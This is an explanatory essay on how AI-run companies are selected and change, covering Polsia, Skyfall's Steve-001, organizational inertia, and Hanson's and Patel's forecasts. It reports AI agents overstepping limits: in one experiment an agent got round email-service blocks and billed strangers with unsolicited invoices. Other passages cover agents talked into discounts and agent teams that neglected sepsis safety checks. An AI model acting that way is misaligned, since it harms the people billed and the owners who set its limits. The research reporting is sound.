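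Among founders in general, easier founding has not raised typical revenue. *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) reports that for single-founder companies registered through Stripe Atlas, median revenue in the first six months fell 23% in 2025, while revenue at the top tenth rose 19%, to 61 times the median. One likely reason for the fall is that easier founding draws in many people with weak ideas who would once have given up before starting.

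### What founding a company still requires

Stripe Atlas can register a company, open its bank account and let it accept payments within two business days. A person still has to be responsible for the company. The IRS requires an individual's name before it issues a company's tax number, and a bank must identify a person who controls the company. In Delaware, where many American start-ups register, a corporation's directors must be human beings.

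The accounts that henrythe9th lists for a new Polsia company do not include a legal registration. A customer in the United States can do business without registering, but is then personally liable for the business's debts. Cera's agents contacted investors and answered their questions during the fundraising, but Cera still had to join the final calls and sign.

The responsible person also has to answer for what the agents do. *Principals* (D'Souza, 2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer in 2022 that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking, which was not the airline's policy. The airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had said, but a Canadian tribunal made it pay. In the Bottleneck Labs experiment, people set up the bank and payment accounts in advance and cancelled the invoices when complaints arrived. An owner on Polsia who reads only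 the nightly report might not learn of such invoices until a stranger complains.

### Companies without human members

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American law may already allow a company with nobody in it. A person forms a limited liability company, writes an operating agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then resigns as its only member. The model statute that many states have adopted dissolves a company after 90 days without members, but Bayern thought the operating agreement could override this rule. Alternatively, two such companies could own each other. Other lawyers, including Matthew Scherer, doubt that courts would accept this reading.

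Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, was alarmed by the idea. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argued that such companies would do best in crime, where having no human controller to punish is the greatest advantage. A ban in one state would achieve little, because a company can move its registration elsewhere and states compete for registrations.

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have since passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These may not stop Bayern's scheme, because the company is the legal person and the program only makes its decisions. An Ohio bill from 2025 comes closer because it would bar AI systems from serving as a company's officers, directors or managers. A company without members would still struggle to open a bank account, since the bank would have nobody to identify.

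If the scheme did work, it would remove the one remaining part of a small online company that can't be copied. One program could then found companies for the price of the filing fees, but each would still have to find customers, which the established businesses that some AI operators buy already have.

### How many new businesses there are

The US Census Bureau counted 3.5 million applications for business tax numbers in 2019, 5.5 million in 2023 and 5.2 million in 2024. Only about a third come from businesses that the Bureau thinks are likely to hire staff. In May 2026 *Fortune* reported that business formations had reached an all-time high, and linked the record to under-employed Americans looking for extra income.

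Chinese law has recognized one-person companies for years. By June 2025 China had more than 16 million of them, over a quarter of all its businesses, according to an industry report quoted in *The Rise of China's One-Person Companies*, which credits AI tools with making such companies practical.

Even if all 7,600 of Polsia's companies had been American and had applied for a tax number, they would have made up only about a third of one percent of American applications in Polsia's first five months. The rise in American applications also began in 2020, well before AI agents could run companies, so most of it must have other causes.

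### Selection among Polsia's companies

So many Polsia companies close every month that selection looks very fast. The companies all have the same agents, so, like the accounts in DXRG's fleet, they can't differ in the ability of their staff. They differ mainly in their ideas and in how much work the owner does. According to henrythe9th, most customers who leave either expected to do nothing themselves or had an idea that nobody wanted. The customers who replace them bring their own ideas, so the surviving companies aren't copied, and this is only what Hodgson and Knudsen call subset selection.

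Polsia could change this by having its "Surprise Me" button suggest ideas that had already made money. Companies that copied those ideas would then compete for the same customers, much as trading funds with the same strategy do.

Methods spread among the companies differently, through shared memory. In an example from henrythe9th, an agent that writes sales emails for one company finds that emojis in the subject line bring more replies. It saves this finding, without the company's name, in a memory file that the sales agents of every other company read. If the method spread only because companies using it grew 10% a month faster than the rest, it would take more than seven years to get from one company in 6,000 to half of them. Through the shared file, it can reach all of them almost at once. In the Price equation, nearly all of the change made through the file belongs to the transmission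 term.

The platform can also test a method much faster than a single company. Suppose emojis raise the reply rate from 2% to 3%. By the rule of thumb for online tests, detecting the difference takes about 3,100 emails with emojis and 3,100 without. A company that sends 20 emails a day would need ten months, whereas 6,000 companies could send enough in a day. But henrythe9th describes agents that save what they found in one company, probably after far fewer emails, so some of the shared lessons may be the result of luck. Even a correct lesson might stop working once thousands of companies were filling the same inboxes with emojis.

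Tools spread in the same way. An early sales agent kept guessing email addresses wrong and asked for access to a professional database, so Cera built the connection. The companies therefore compete less on methods than their number suggests. In Hodgson and Knudsen's terms, the prompts, tools and shared memory are the replicators, and the platform is the interactor whose success determines whether they spread. If Polsia failed, its methods might disappear with it, even if a few of its customers were doing well.

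Selection among platforms is much coarser because there are few of them. By Yudkowsky's measure, picking one platform out of eight supplies three bits of information, so most improvements would have to come from design and testing inside each platform.

Polsia may not need successful customers to succeed as a platform. Cera says the subscription roughly covers its costs, which should make Polsia's profit depend on its 20% share of what the companies earn. But Polsia also sells extras, such as an hour of uninterrupted agent time for $19, and with enough publicity it can replace the half of its new customers who cancel in their first month. It could therefore outgrow a rival whose customers earn more. Investors valued Polsia at $250 million without any public evidence of how many of its companies made money.

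Cera expects companies that are not at least 80% autonomous to fail in 2026, because rivals run by agents will copy their ideas and grow at almost no cost. Polsia faces the same threat. Cera built it alone with about $800 a month in AI subscriptions, on a model that anyone can rent, so a competitor could probably reproduce much of the software. The shared memory, which grows with every company on the platform, would be harder to reproduce, but it is only worth protecting if its lessons are true.

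## Skyfall's three businesses and how easily AI-run companies change

Polsia can change how thousands of companies write their sales emails by adding a line to one shared file. Companies staffed by people rarely change that quickly, which the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman attributed partly to selection in 1984. Their theory of structural inertia holds that firms that keep the same structure tend to outlive firms that keep reorganizing. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, now owns three small businesses run by a system that rewrites its own rules. They are a small test of what happens when much of that inertia is gone.

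### Why selection favours firms that resist change

Hannan and Freeman argued that customers, investors and regulators reward organizations that produce reliable results and can explain what they did and why. An organization can do both only if it reproduces its structure every day, with the same jobs, rules and chain of command. Kelly and Amburgey (1991), who tested the theory on airlines, explain that organizations do this by formalizing their goals and standardizing their activities, and that both steps create strong pressure against change. Selection for reliability therefore also favors organizations that are hard to change.

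The theory is mainly about four core features, listed here from hardest to easiest to change: the mission, the form of authority, the core technology (including employees' skills) and the marketing strategy. Hannan and Freeman's example was a university, which often replaces its textbooks but would find it very hard to switch from liberal arts to vocational training.

Changing a core feature of an organization raises its risk of failure even if the new version is better. Staff have to relearn their routines, a change in one department forces changes in others, and the firm misses opportunities while it adjusts. Employees and customers may also resent that the organization is no longer the one they chose. In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) used a formal version of the theory to show that when no new organizations enter a population, its median level of inertia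 rises over time.

### A test on Silicon Valley start-ups

Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, studied young technology firms whose founders had described how they originally meant to employ people. Some founders wanted to attract staff with interesting work, others with a sense of belonging or with money. They also differed in how they chose staff and controlled the work. The researchers compared each founder's model with the current chief executive's and found that nearly half the firms had changed models. They then followed 154 firms until June 2001, and 28 failed.

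They estimated each firm's hazard, the chance that a firm still in business fails in the next month. An estimated effect b multiplies the hazard by eᵇ.

| What had changed | Estimated effect b | Hazard, compared with firms where neither had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Employment model only | 1.18 | 3.3 times |
| Chief executive only (replaced by an outsider) | −0.12 | 0.9 times |
| Both | 1.13 | 3.1 times |

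Changing the employment model roughly tripled the risk of failure, while the effect of a new chief executive alone was too small to tell from chance. But the underlying risk was low, with 28 failures in 8,657 months of observation, or about 4% a year. If half the firms had changed their model, the rate would be about 2% a year for firms that kept it and 6% for firms that changed it. At those rates, selection would take more than 50 years to raise the share of firms that kept their model from half to nine tenths.

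Some firms may change how they treat staff because they are already in trouble. Hannan and his co-authors recorded the changes before the failures, adjusted for revenue, and found that little besides industry, revenue and age predicted which firms would change. But they had no revenue figures for 32% of the months and entered zero instead. In a summary for Stanford, Rigoglioso (2007) quotes Hannan as saying that firms often make these changes to cut costs, and mentions pressure from investors during a financial crunch. So in some cases the trouble probably came before the change.

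Among the 42 firms that went public during the study, market value grew 5% a month more slowly at those that had changed their model. Hannan and colleagues calculate that after three years, a firm that had kept its model would be worth 5.8 times as much as one that had changed it. Their estimates also imply that such gaps close by about 2% a month, which reduces the ratio to about 3.6.

Evidence from other industries gives this some support. *Resetting the Clock* (Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett, 1993) examined 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years and found that a change immediately raised the risk of failure. Results elsewhere have been mixed, partly because older and larger organizations have more rules to disrupt but also more money to survive it.

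The start-up result may apply only weakly to an AI-staffed firm, because the harmful change was in how the start-up treated its employees. The researchers attribute much of the damage to staff whose expectations the start-up had broken. An AI agent will not resign because it dislikes a new management style. An AI-staffed firm would still have to make its other routines fit the change, and its customers could still object.

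### Steve-001

Skyfall's founders earlier built Maluuba, a deep learning company that Microsoft bought in 2017. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (July 2026) described their plan to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and double its revenue within six months. An AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. People would keep only legal duties, such as signing documents and filing taxes.

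By November Skyfall had three businesses, run by a network of AI agents called Steve-001. According to *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026), one had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another's was still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to judge. Skyfall AI says the second had been losing revenue for five years and has now stabilized.

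These are Skyfall's own figures, with no comparison group. The 127.7% growth covers a quarter, but Skyfall had run that business on Steve for only a little over two months, so some of the growth may have come earlier. The percentage could also reflect a small starting base, since one new customer could be enough to take a business from $1,000 a month to $2,277. The fact that all three businesses are still open means little, because a firm with a 6% yearly risk of failure has a 99% chance of lasting two months.

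Steve's changes to its own organization are more informative. During a website update, a growth agent and an engineering agent kept passing the task of publishing the new version back and forth, because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access to do it. After this one incident, Steve changed its rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. In Hannan and Freeman's terms, this was a small change to the form of authority, which they rank as the second hardest feature of an organization to alter.

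| Core feature, hardest to change first | Who can change it in Skyfall's businesses |
|---|---|
| Mission | The human owner, who sets the goals |
| Form of authority | Steve, which gave the coordinating agent its new power |
| Core technology and skills | Steve, which can rewrite its own code, instructions and tests |
| Marketing strategy | Steve, which tests customer emails and adopts the best versions |

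The owner also sets permissions. Before Steve acts, a separate program checks the action against the owner's rules and those Steve has learned, then allows it, allows it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner might allow refunds of up to $30 and require approval for larger ones. The program records each decision along with the rule it applied, so the owner can look up why Steve issued a refund in September even if the rules changed in October. This gives Skyfall much of the accountability that Hannan and Freeman thought required a stable structure.

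### Changing quickly without good judgement

Inertia also protects firms from their own bad ideas. The Qwen 3.8 agent in Bottleneck Labs' experiment, which was offering paid software audits, changed its way of reaching customers twice within three days. When its email service limited it, it bought a subscription to another one. The second service blocked it after 113 more messages, and it switched to the unsolicited invoices. It had considered whether sending them was too aggressive and concluded that this was "a legitimate sales action". Its invoices came to $12,350, and the Grok 4.5 agent's brought the total to $12,431.

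The seven agents together spent about $2,800 on running the models and $360 on purchases, and earned nothing. In an ordinary company, a clerk would probably have refused to bill a stranger. One rule in Skyfall's permission system could prevent such billing, but the owner would have to think of the rule first.

Anthropic's Project Vend, in which Claude runs a small shop in the company's offices, suggests that fixed procedures help agents too. In the first phase the shop lost money, partly because staff talked the agent into discounts. For the second phase, described in December 2025, Anthropic moved the agent to newer models, gave it better tools and an AI boss, and made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic thought the compulsory checks helped a great deal but was less impressed by the AI boss, which approved most requests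 to be lenient with customers. Because Anthropic changed the models and the procedures over the same period, their effects can't be separated.

Skyfall's earlier research suggests another limit. *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game in which the player manages a park and makes one decision each morning, such as building a ride or hiring a mechanic. Visitors behave partly at random, so the same decision can have different results. Expert human players did 11.4 times as well as the AI systems on the easy version, which lasts 50 days, and 15.3 times as well on the medium version, which lasts 100.

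Practice did not fix this. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues gave agents 100 practice days in which they could undo decisions, grant themselves money and write notes for the real game, but they still failed to learn how the park worked. A firm with that weakness could reorganize every night without improving. The models date from 2025, though, and the basic agents could see only the last five days of play. Agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply since then, so current agents would probably do better.

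Skyfall has tried to fill the gap with what it calls a world model, a program built from the business's records that represents how customers, product use, revenue and costs are related. Steve uses it to forecast the effect of an action, then compares the forecast with the result and corrects the program. Skyfall has not shown how accurate the forecasts are.

### When firms adapt instead of being replaced

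When companies reorganize quickly, selection contributes less to the change. In the earlier example of 1,000 depots, half load in the evening and grow 10% a year as a result. If 90% of the other depots adopt evening loading within a year, instead of 5%, the share that load in the evening rises from 50% to 95%, and selection accounts for only 2.4 of those 45 points. In the second year selection adds just 0.4 points, because few slower-growing depots remain.

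Selection then acts mainly on what firms can't change quickly, such as their customers, capital, licences and reputation. It can also act on how well they choose their changes. Two firms may have the same staff and the same ability to reorganize, but one may test its ideas properly while the other copies whatever worked recently. The firm that tests its ideas should grow faster, at least in trades where results come soon enough to show the difference.

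Adaptation is mostly good for the people involved, since a firm that adapts does not leave its customers and creditors stranded. But it replaces selection well only if firms can tell which practice is better. Where that takes years, as with medicines, a firm that reorganizes every night will mostly be reacting to luck.

### Success that a copy can't inherit

Constant change also makes success harder to pass on. If an owner copies the firm with the best results of the year, the copy gets the practices the firm has in December, and the firm may have earned its profit with different ones. Suppose a firm replaces a share m of its practices at random each month, and the owner judges it after T months. The average share of each month's practices that are still in use at the end is

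share still in use = (1 − (1 − m)ᵀ) / (m × T)

| Practices replaced each month | Judged after 3 months | After 1 year | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 60% | 21% |
| 50% | 58% | 17% | 4% |

If all practices matter equally and the new ones are on average no better than the typical firm's, the copy keeps about the same percentage of the original's advantage as of its practices. The rest counts as a loss in the Price equation's transmission term, even though the copying was perfect. The loss is smaller if most of the firm's changes are improvements.

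Levinthal and Posen (2007), in *Myopia of Selection*, studied a related problem with simulated firms. Each firm had 20 yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depended on seven others. Over 100 rounds, 200 firms looked for improvements by changing one choice at a time. Meanwhile, the simulation kept removing firms, and weaker firms were more likely to be removed. Under strong selection, only about 5% survived.

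The firms used different methods of change. Without selection, all the methods led to the same average performance in the end, but with some of them performance fluctuated more along the way. Levinthal and Posen counted a survivor as an error if it was not among the firms that would have been best in round 100.

| Method of change | Correlation between results in rounds 15 and 100 | Errors among survivors |
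|---|---|---|
| Evaluate each change before making it | 0.52 | 65% |
| Make each change, then see whether it helped | 0.36 | 71% |
| Evaluate first, but leave half the business alone until round 30 | 0.27 | 77% |

Random survival would have produced errors about 95% of the time, so selection helped in every case. It helped less where a firm's current results poorly predicted its later ones. Firms in the last row looked good early on, but much of what they had learned about the first half of the business became obsolete once they turned to the other half.

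An AI-run firm that tests ideas in an accurate simulator resembles the first row, and one that tries every idea on its customers resembles the second. Levinthal and Posen also assumed that the way a firm changes stays the same. Steve can rewrite its own planning and testing, so even an ability to choose good changes may not last long enough for selection to favour it.

An owner can solve part of this problem by saving every version of an AI-run firm's files and copying the one that was running in a good quarter, which a human firm can't do with its staff. Skyfall AI records each change Steve makes and its effect in later runs. But restoring an old version works only if the conditions that made it successful still hold, including the underlying model.

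### When a supplier replaces the model

Many firms rent their AI model from a developer, who decides when to withdraw it. Claude Fable alone went through versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in 2026. For an AI-staffed firm, switching models is like replacing every employee overnight while keeping the job descriptions. Hannan and Freeman would have called that a change to the core technology. Every firm that uses the model makes the switch at about the same time.

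If the new model makes all these firms 3% more productive, none gains on the others, so the average rises through the transmission term without any selection. A temporary drop in quality that hit them all equally would not change their ranking either, though rivals with human staff or a different model would gain customers.

Replacing the model is unlikely to affect all firms equally, because each has fitted its prompts and procedures to the old one. The SkillsBench tests showed how much the value of the same written procedures can depend on the model and its supporting software. Let r be the correlation between how well different configurations work on the old model and on the new one. An owner who copied a configuration two standard deviations better than average can expect it to be 2r standard deviations better after the switch. If r is 0.5, half the lead disappears, and a second replacement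 of the same kind would leave a quarter. If an owner needs a year to judge a configuration and the developer replaces the model every six months, the owner will always be copying firms that succeeded on a model that has since been replaced. Nobody seems to have measured r for whole businesses, and if it is close to 1, this problem is minor.

When firms all make the same change at once, they are also more likely to fail together. Suppose 1,000 firms each make a change that has a 2% chance of ruining the firm. If the changes are unrelated, about 20 firms fail, almost never more than 40, and their customers can move to the other 980. If all 1,000 instead switch to the same new model, and there is a 2% chance that it has a flaw that ruins any firm using it, the average is still 20 failures, but there is a 2% chance that every firm fails at once. Polsia's companies, which all run on Claude, face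 this kind of risk, though most flaws would be much less serious.

Firms can reduce the danger by switching models at different times, much as staggered decisions prevented most crashes among the 400 agents in Wang and Saxena's simulated market. A platform could move a tenth of its companies to the new model a month early and watch their sales before moving the rest, which would also let it estimate r. This works only if the developer keeps the old model available long enough. A firm that runs an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, can keep the old version indefinitely but may fall behind rivals that have moved to a better one.

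## Hanson's and Patel's forecasts of economies built on copied workers

Polsia and Skyfall use agents in small businesses that still need people to own them and sign on their behalf. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have each worked out what might happen if copies could do nearly every job. Hanson considers copies of human minds, and Patel considers copies of AI models. Both expect copying to make firms larger and competition faster, which raises the question of how many competitors would remain.

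### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, imagines that engineers can scan a human brain and run a model of it, with the same connections, on a computer. He calls the result an em, short for emulation. An em has the memories, skills and habits of the scanned person. A copy of an em starts with all of these and then has its own experiences. Ems can run at different speeds, and Hanson expects a typical one to think about 1,000 times as fast as a person. He assumes that brains remain too poorly understood for anyone to redesign an em beyond a limited set of tweaks.

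If it costs $2 an hour to rent the hardware for one em, and a skilled em can earn $50, whoever controls that em can start another copy and gain $48 an hour. As copies multiply, they push wages down and hardware rents up until the two nearly meet and copying is no longer profitable. Once ems from about 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and about 1,000 useful tweaks exist, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware, power and cooling. Ordinary people could not compete for most jobs at those wages, though he thinks they would live comfortably on the margins.

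### Why a few hundred people would supply most of the workers

A mediocre accountant has clients today because the best accountant has only so many hours. Copying removes that limit, and when wages are close to running costs, a small difference in skill determines who works. If a copy of the best accountant does $2.20 worth of work an hour on hardware that costs $2 an hour, a copy of someone 15% less productive does $1.87 worth, which is not enough to pay for the hardware.

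Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 most productive originals, who would be as exceptional as Olympic champions or heads of state. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, describes a society of a few hundred to a thousand originals, each with possibly billions or trillions of copies.

Choosing 1,000 people from eight billion would supply up to 23 bits of selection by Yudkowsky's measure, far more than any round of bankruptcies. This would leave little variety among individuals, but there could still be plenty among teams, because a thousand originals can form about eight trillion teams of five. Hanson expects firms to copy whole teams that work well together. He also expects ems to want little variation in productivity among workers but a lot among trainees, which makes sense if a trainer can copy the best trainee and ignore the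 others. This is close to the mixture of variety and exact copying that did best in March's simulation.

### Clans

Hanson calls all the copies of one original a clan. He expects members of a clan to trust one another more than identical twins do, since they share a past as well as a temperament. A clan can also benefit from training a single member, because it can then copy the result. A clan would negotiate wages, borrow money and accept liability as a unit, so an employer cheated by one "John" could hold the other Johns responsible.

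In Hanson's economy, clans compete to supply labour, and firms hire from several of them. He expects larger firms than today's, with higher market shares and lower profit margins, and more support for hostile takeovers. Weak firms and methods would disappear sooner. But clans also create a conflict of interest that today's firms don't have, because a manager may favour copies of himself over better workers. Hanson thinks this nepotism would be a bigger problem than family nepotism and that ems would need strong rules against it.

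### An economy that doubles in weeks

A simple formula shows why copied workers might speed up growth:

output = K^a × L^(1 − a)

K is the amount of machinery and buildings, L is the amount of labour, and a is about one third. If K doubles and L stays the same, output rises by only 26%, because the same people have to run twice as many machines. Factories can't make people, so the supply of labour limits growth. In Hanson's economy, factories make computers, and a computer running a copied em is a worker. K and L can then double together, which doubles output.

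Hanson bases his estimate that the economy would double every few weeks on how long a factory takes to produce its own weight in equipment, and on past jumps in growth rates. Farming societies grew much faster than foragers, and industrial societies grew faster still. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. At one doubling a month, it would grow 17-million-fold in two years, which would take 360 years at today's pace. The historical evidence is weak because there have been only two such jumps. The factory estimate is stronger evidence, but it holds only if mines, power stations and chip plants expand just as fast.

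A firm gains market share only by growing faster than its rivals, so faster growth for every firm would not speed up selection. Customers who think faster would matter more. An em that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person experiences a year in under nine hours, so a firm with em customers could learn the same day how many renewed an annual subscription. Tests on crops or human patients would take as long as they do now.

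### Copies that act as one organism

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related ems whose members accept deletion when it helps the group.

People work best when they are rested and interested. A superorganism could save an em in that state, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity several times for tasks that take less than an hour. The superorganism could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could test one em's loyalty thoroughly and then copy that em as often as it liked. Deleting copies regularly, before experience changed their values, would keep the transmission term in the Price equation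 close to zero.

When wages barely cover running costs, even a modest advantage lets groups of ems (emulated human minds) that accept deletion outbid others for computers, and ems that refuse can no longer afford to run. A country could ban deleting ems, but if economies double in weeks, a country without the ban could soon be far more powerful.

An improved em that copied itself without limit would drive its wage down to its running cost. A superorganism, whose members share aims, could also limit its numbers and keep the profit, much as a trading firm does when no other firm uses its strategy.

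Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He pointed out that in biology and business, strong loyalty is common in small groups and rare in large ones. Copies that do different jobs adapt to those jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that keeps restarting a single version would therefore get workers who are reasonably good at every job but worse at each than a specialist. Contracts could also provide most of the same gains, because an em could agree before copying itself that the copy will end when its money runs out. Hanson concluded that copying might make organizations somewhat larger, but saw no reason to expect a single organism the size of a civilization.

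Hanson's point about merging is persuasive for brains but less so for AI agents that keep their lessons in text files, because Polsia already pools such lessons across thousands of companies.

### Objections to *The Age of Em*

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, argued on Econlib (2016) that Hanson had underestimated the effect of selection. In his book, Hanson often reasons that because people behave a certain way, their copies will too. Caplan asked why employers who copy only a tiny fraction of people wouldn't choose the most robot-like ones, humble workaholics with almost no personal life. Hanson does expect ems to work perhaps 12 hours a day, but he also expects them to be married, religious and extraverted. Caplan's objection weakens these social predictions more than the wage forecast, which depends only on cheap copying and open competition.

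A bigger problem is that AI agents came before ems, or brain emulations. Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when the first ems arrived. In late 2026 there are no human ems, but AI agents can already do two fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The arguments about wages and growth still apply, because they require only that workers can be copied. Hanson's account of clans, the groups formed by copies of one person, applies less well, because AI workers descend from a few dozen models instead of 1,000 people, and copies of the same model work for rival firms without sharing money or responsibility.

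### Patel's fully automated firm

Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, assumes AI models that can do basically anything a person can, instead of Hanson's brain scans. He developed the essay with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and is only 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

The essay begins by arguing that if an engineer like Google's Jeff Dean were an AI, a company could run thousands of copies of him. Today it can't get more engineers like him, whatever it pays. The company could afford to train him far more deeply, because it would spread the cost over all the copies. It could also copy a team, including how its members complement one another. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, expect such copying to include tacit knowledge, because copying a model's weights to another machine copies that knowledge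 too.

Copying managers might change firms even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't oversee every product, so he relies on about 30,000 middle managers, who may misunderstand him or pursue aims of their own. Patel imagines replacing them all with copies of an AI Pichai that review every piece of code and answer every customer, following the same plan.

Copies could also pass on what they learn to a central AI, which would merge their experience by reading summaries, exchanging internal representations directly, or editing its own weights. Since a job would cost only the computing power it uses, the firm could put more computing power into its most important decisions. Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for an AI chief executive.

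This would make firms evolvable, meaning a successful firm could have descendants that resemble it and compete in turn. Patel accepts Gwern's argument that firms can't replicate because they consist of people. If Elon Musk were an AI, an investor could start 100 copies in 100 industries, give each one $100 million, and then copy the best resulting companies, including their managers. An improvement in one generation could then last long enough for the next to build on it.

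Selection needs companies or departments that differ, however, and a firm that merges every lesson into one central mind removes those differences. Patel argues that millions of AIs would have more ideas than a few thousand people, as larger societies do, but the copies would share one background, unlike the people in a large society. In Begin and colleagues' quiz, ten agents built on one small model were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. An automated firm would have to keep some of its copies separate, and so lose some of the benefit of merging.

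### One giant firm

Patel asks why other firms would exist at all if a company could copy whichever worker it needed instead of paying an outside supplier. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because organizing work internally is often cheaper than arranging each job through the market. When internal coordination gets cheaper, firms grow. Patel expects firms whose staff share information perfectly to become much larger than today's, though he doesn't think a single firm is inevitable.

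Coase's theory doesn't settle how AI will affect firm size, because AI agents should also make it cheaper to find suppliers, compare offers and enforce contracts. Chatterji and colleagues add that AI might make trade secrets hard to hide, which would change what a firm gains or risks by buying from outsiders. They leave the question open.

If one firm did take over, selection among firms would end. As with the depots, selection is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is now the market share of the better kind of firm, and this product is zero when one firm has the whole market.

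| Share of the better kind of firm | p × (1 − p) | Selection, as a percentage of its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 4% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 4% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

If one firm out of 1,000 displaces all the others, the takeover supplies about ten bits of selection, and selection among firms then ends. Because the takeover is a single contest, luck may decide the winner. The winner's bad habits would spread along with its good ones, and no rival would remain to expose them.

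Patel answers that the market would still check the firm's internal plans through profits and losses. That check is weak for a firm without rivals, because its customers have nowhere else to go and it can earn large profits even as it gets worse. He also suggests that the firm could hold a contest among its departments and give the winners more money and computing power. This would restore selection inside the firm, but managers would choose the measure of success, and departments would evolve to satisfy them. Patel foresees that shareholders would find it harder to tell whether an AI chief executive was serving them, since it would know nearly everything about the company and they would know almost nothing.

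### Do copies of one agent look after the firm?

Patel argues that a firm run by copies would have no employees with aims of their own. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that teams of identical agents can neglect a shared goal even when no agent has a conflicting aim.

In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, while a missed case was fatal. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The test group had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient.

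Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager split it among eight programmers who all ran on the same model. Each arrangement ran about 30 times per model. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. The table shows how much lower the teams scored on safety, measured as the percentage of sepsis cases caught or the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

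| Model | Sepsis: team compared with one agent | News: team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 points | −3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 point | −12 to −17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 points | −12 to −17 points |

Another model read the agents' records to find out why. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished sepsis program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Each programmer tended to stay within its own part of the job. Averaged over the models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team. Adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference to four points, so these habits account for 84% of it.

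That percentage is probably a little too high. The model that read the records had access to each run's outcome, so it may have searched the bad runs more thoroughly for faults, even though it had to quote evidence. The same habits explained less of the gap in the news task, where they consistently mattered only for Opus 4.7. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, teams did clearly worse on ethics with Opus 4.1, but the gap was smaller for most of the other models. All the models were made by Anthropic.

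The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file. On average this raised the sepsis score by 32 points over the ordinary team's. Asking the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help. A fully automated firm would therefore still need something like management, even if every manager and worker were the same model. The remedy is easy to copy because it is a few paragraphs in a prompt. But a program that misses patients also treats fewer of them and costs less, so a firm that judged its teams by monthly costs would copy the wrong teams.

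### What it costs to run a copy

Patel writes that one more copy of a star engineer would cost "pennies". The price of a given level of ability is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

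The cost of matching a score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, but at 4.7-fold a year two years later. Estimates also vary by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on a harder one.

If an agent for a certain job costs $10,000 a year now and that cost falls 13-fold each year, it will be about $770 next year and $59 the year after. By Hanson's reasoning, the wage for that job would fall almost as far. But firms pay for finished work, not for answers to test questions. As one reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out, the cost of finished work also includes failed attempts, checks and a person's approval, and those costs probably fall more slowly. The best agents are also still expensive. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents each used about $400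 of computing in three days, or nearly $50,000 a year if they ran continuously.

The supply of computers also limits the number of copies. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, doubling about every five and a half months. Part of that came from using chips more efficiently, since raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You finds similar growth in the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. Hanson's doubling in weeks is still possible, because he assumes that copied workers build the factories, but this limit holds until they do. A firm that wants a hundred times as many agents in a month has to rent most of the computers from somebody else, and bidding for them will raise the price.

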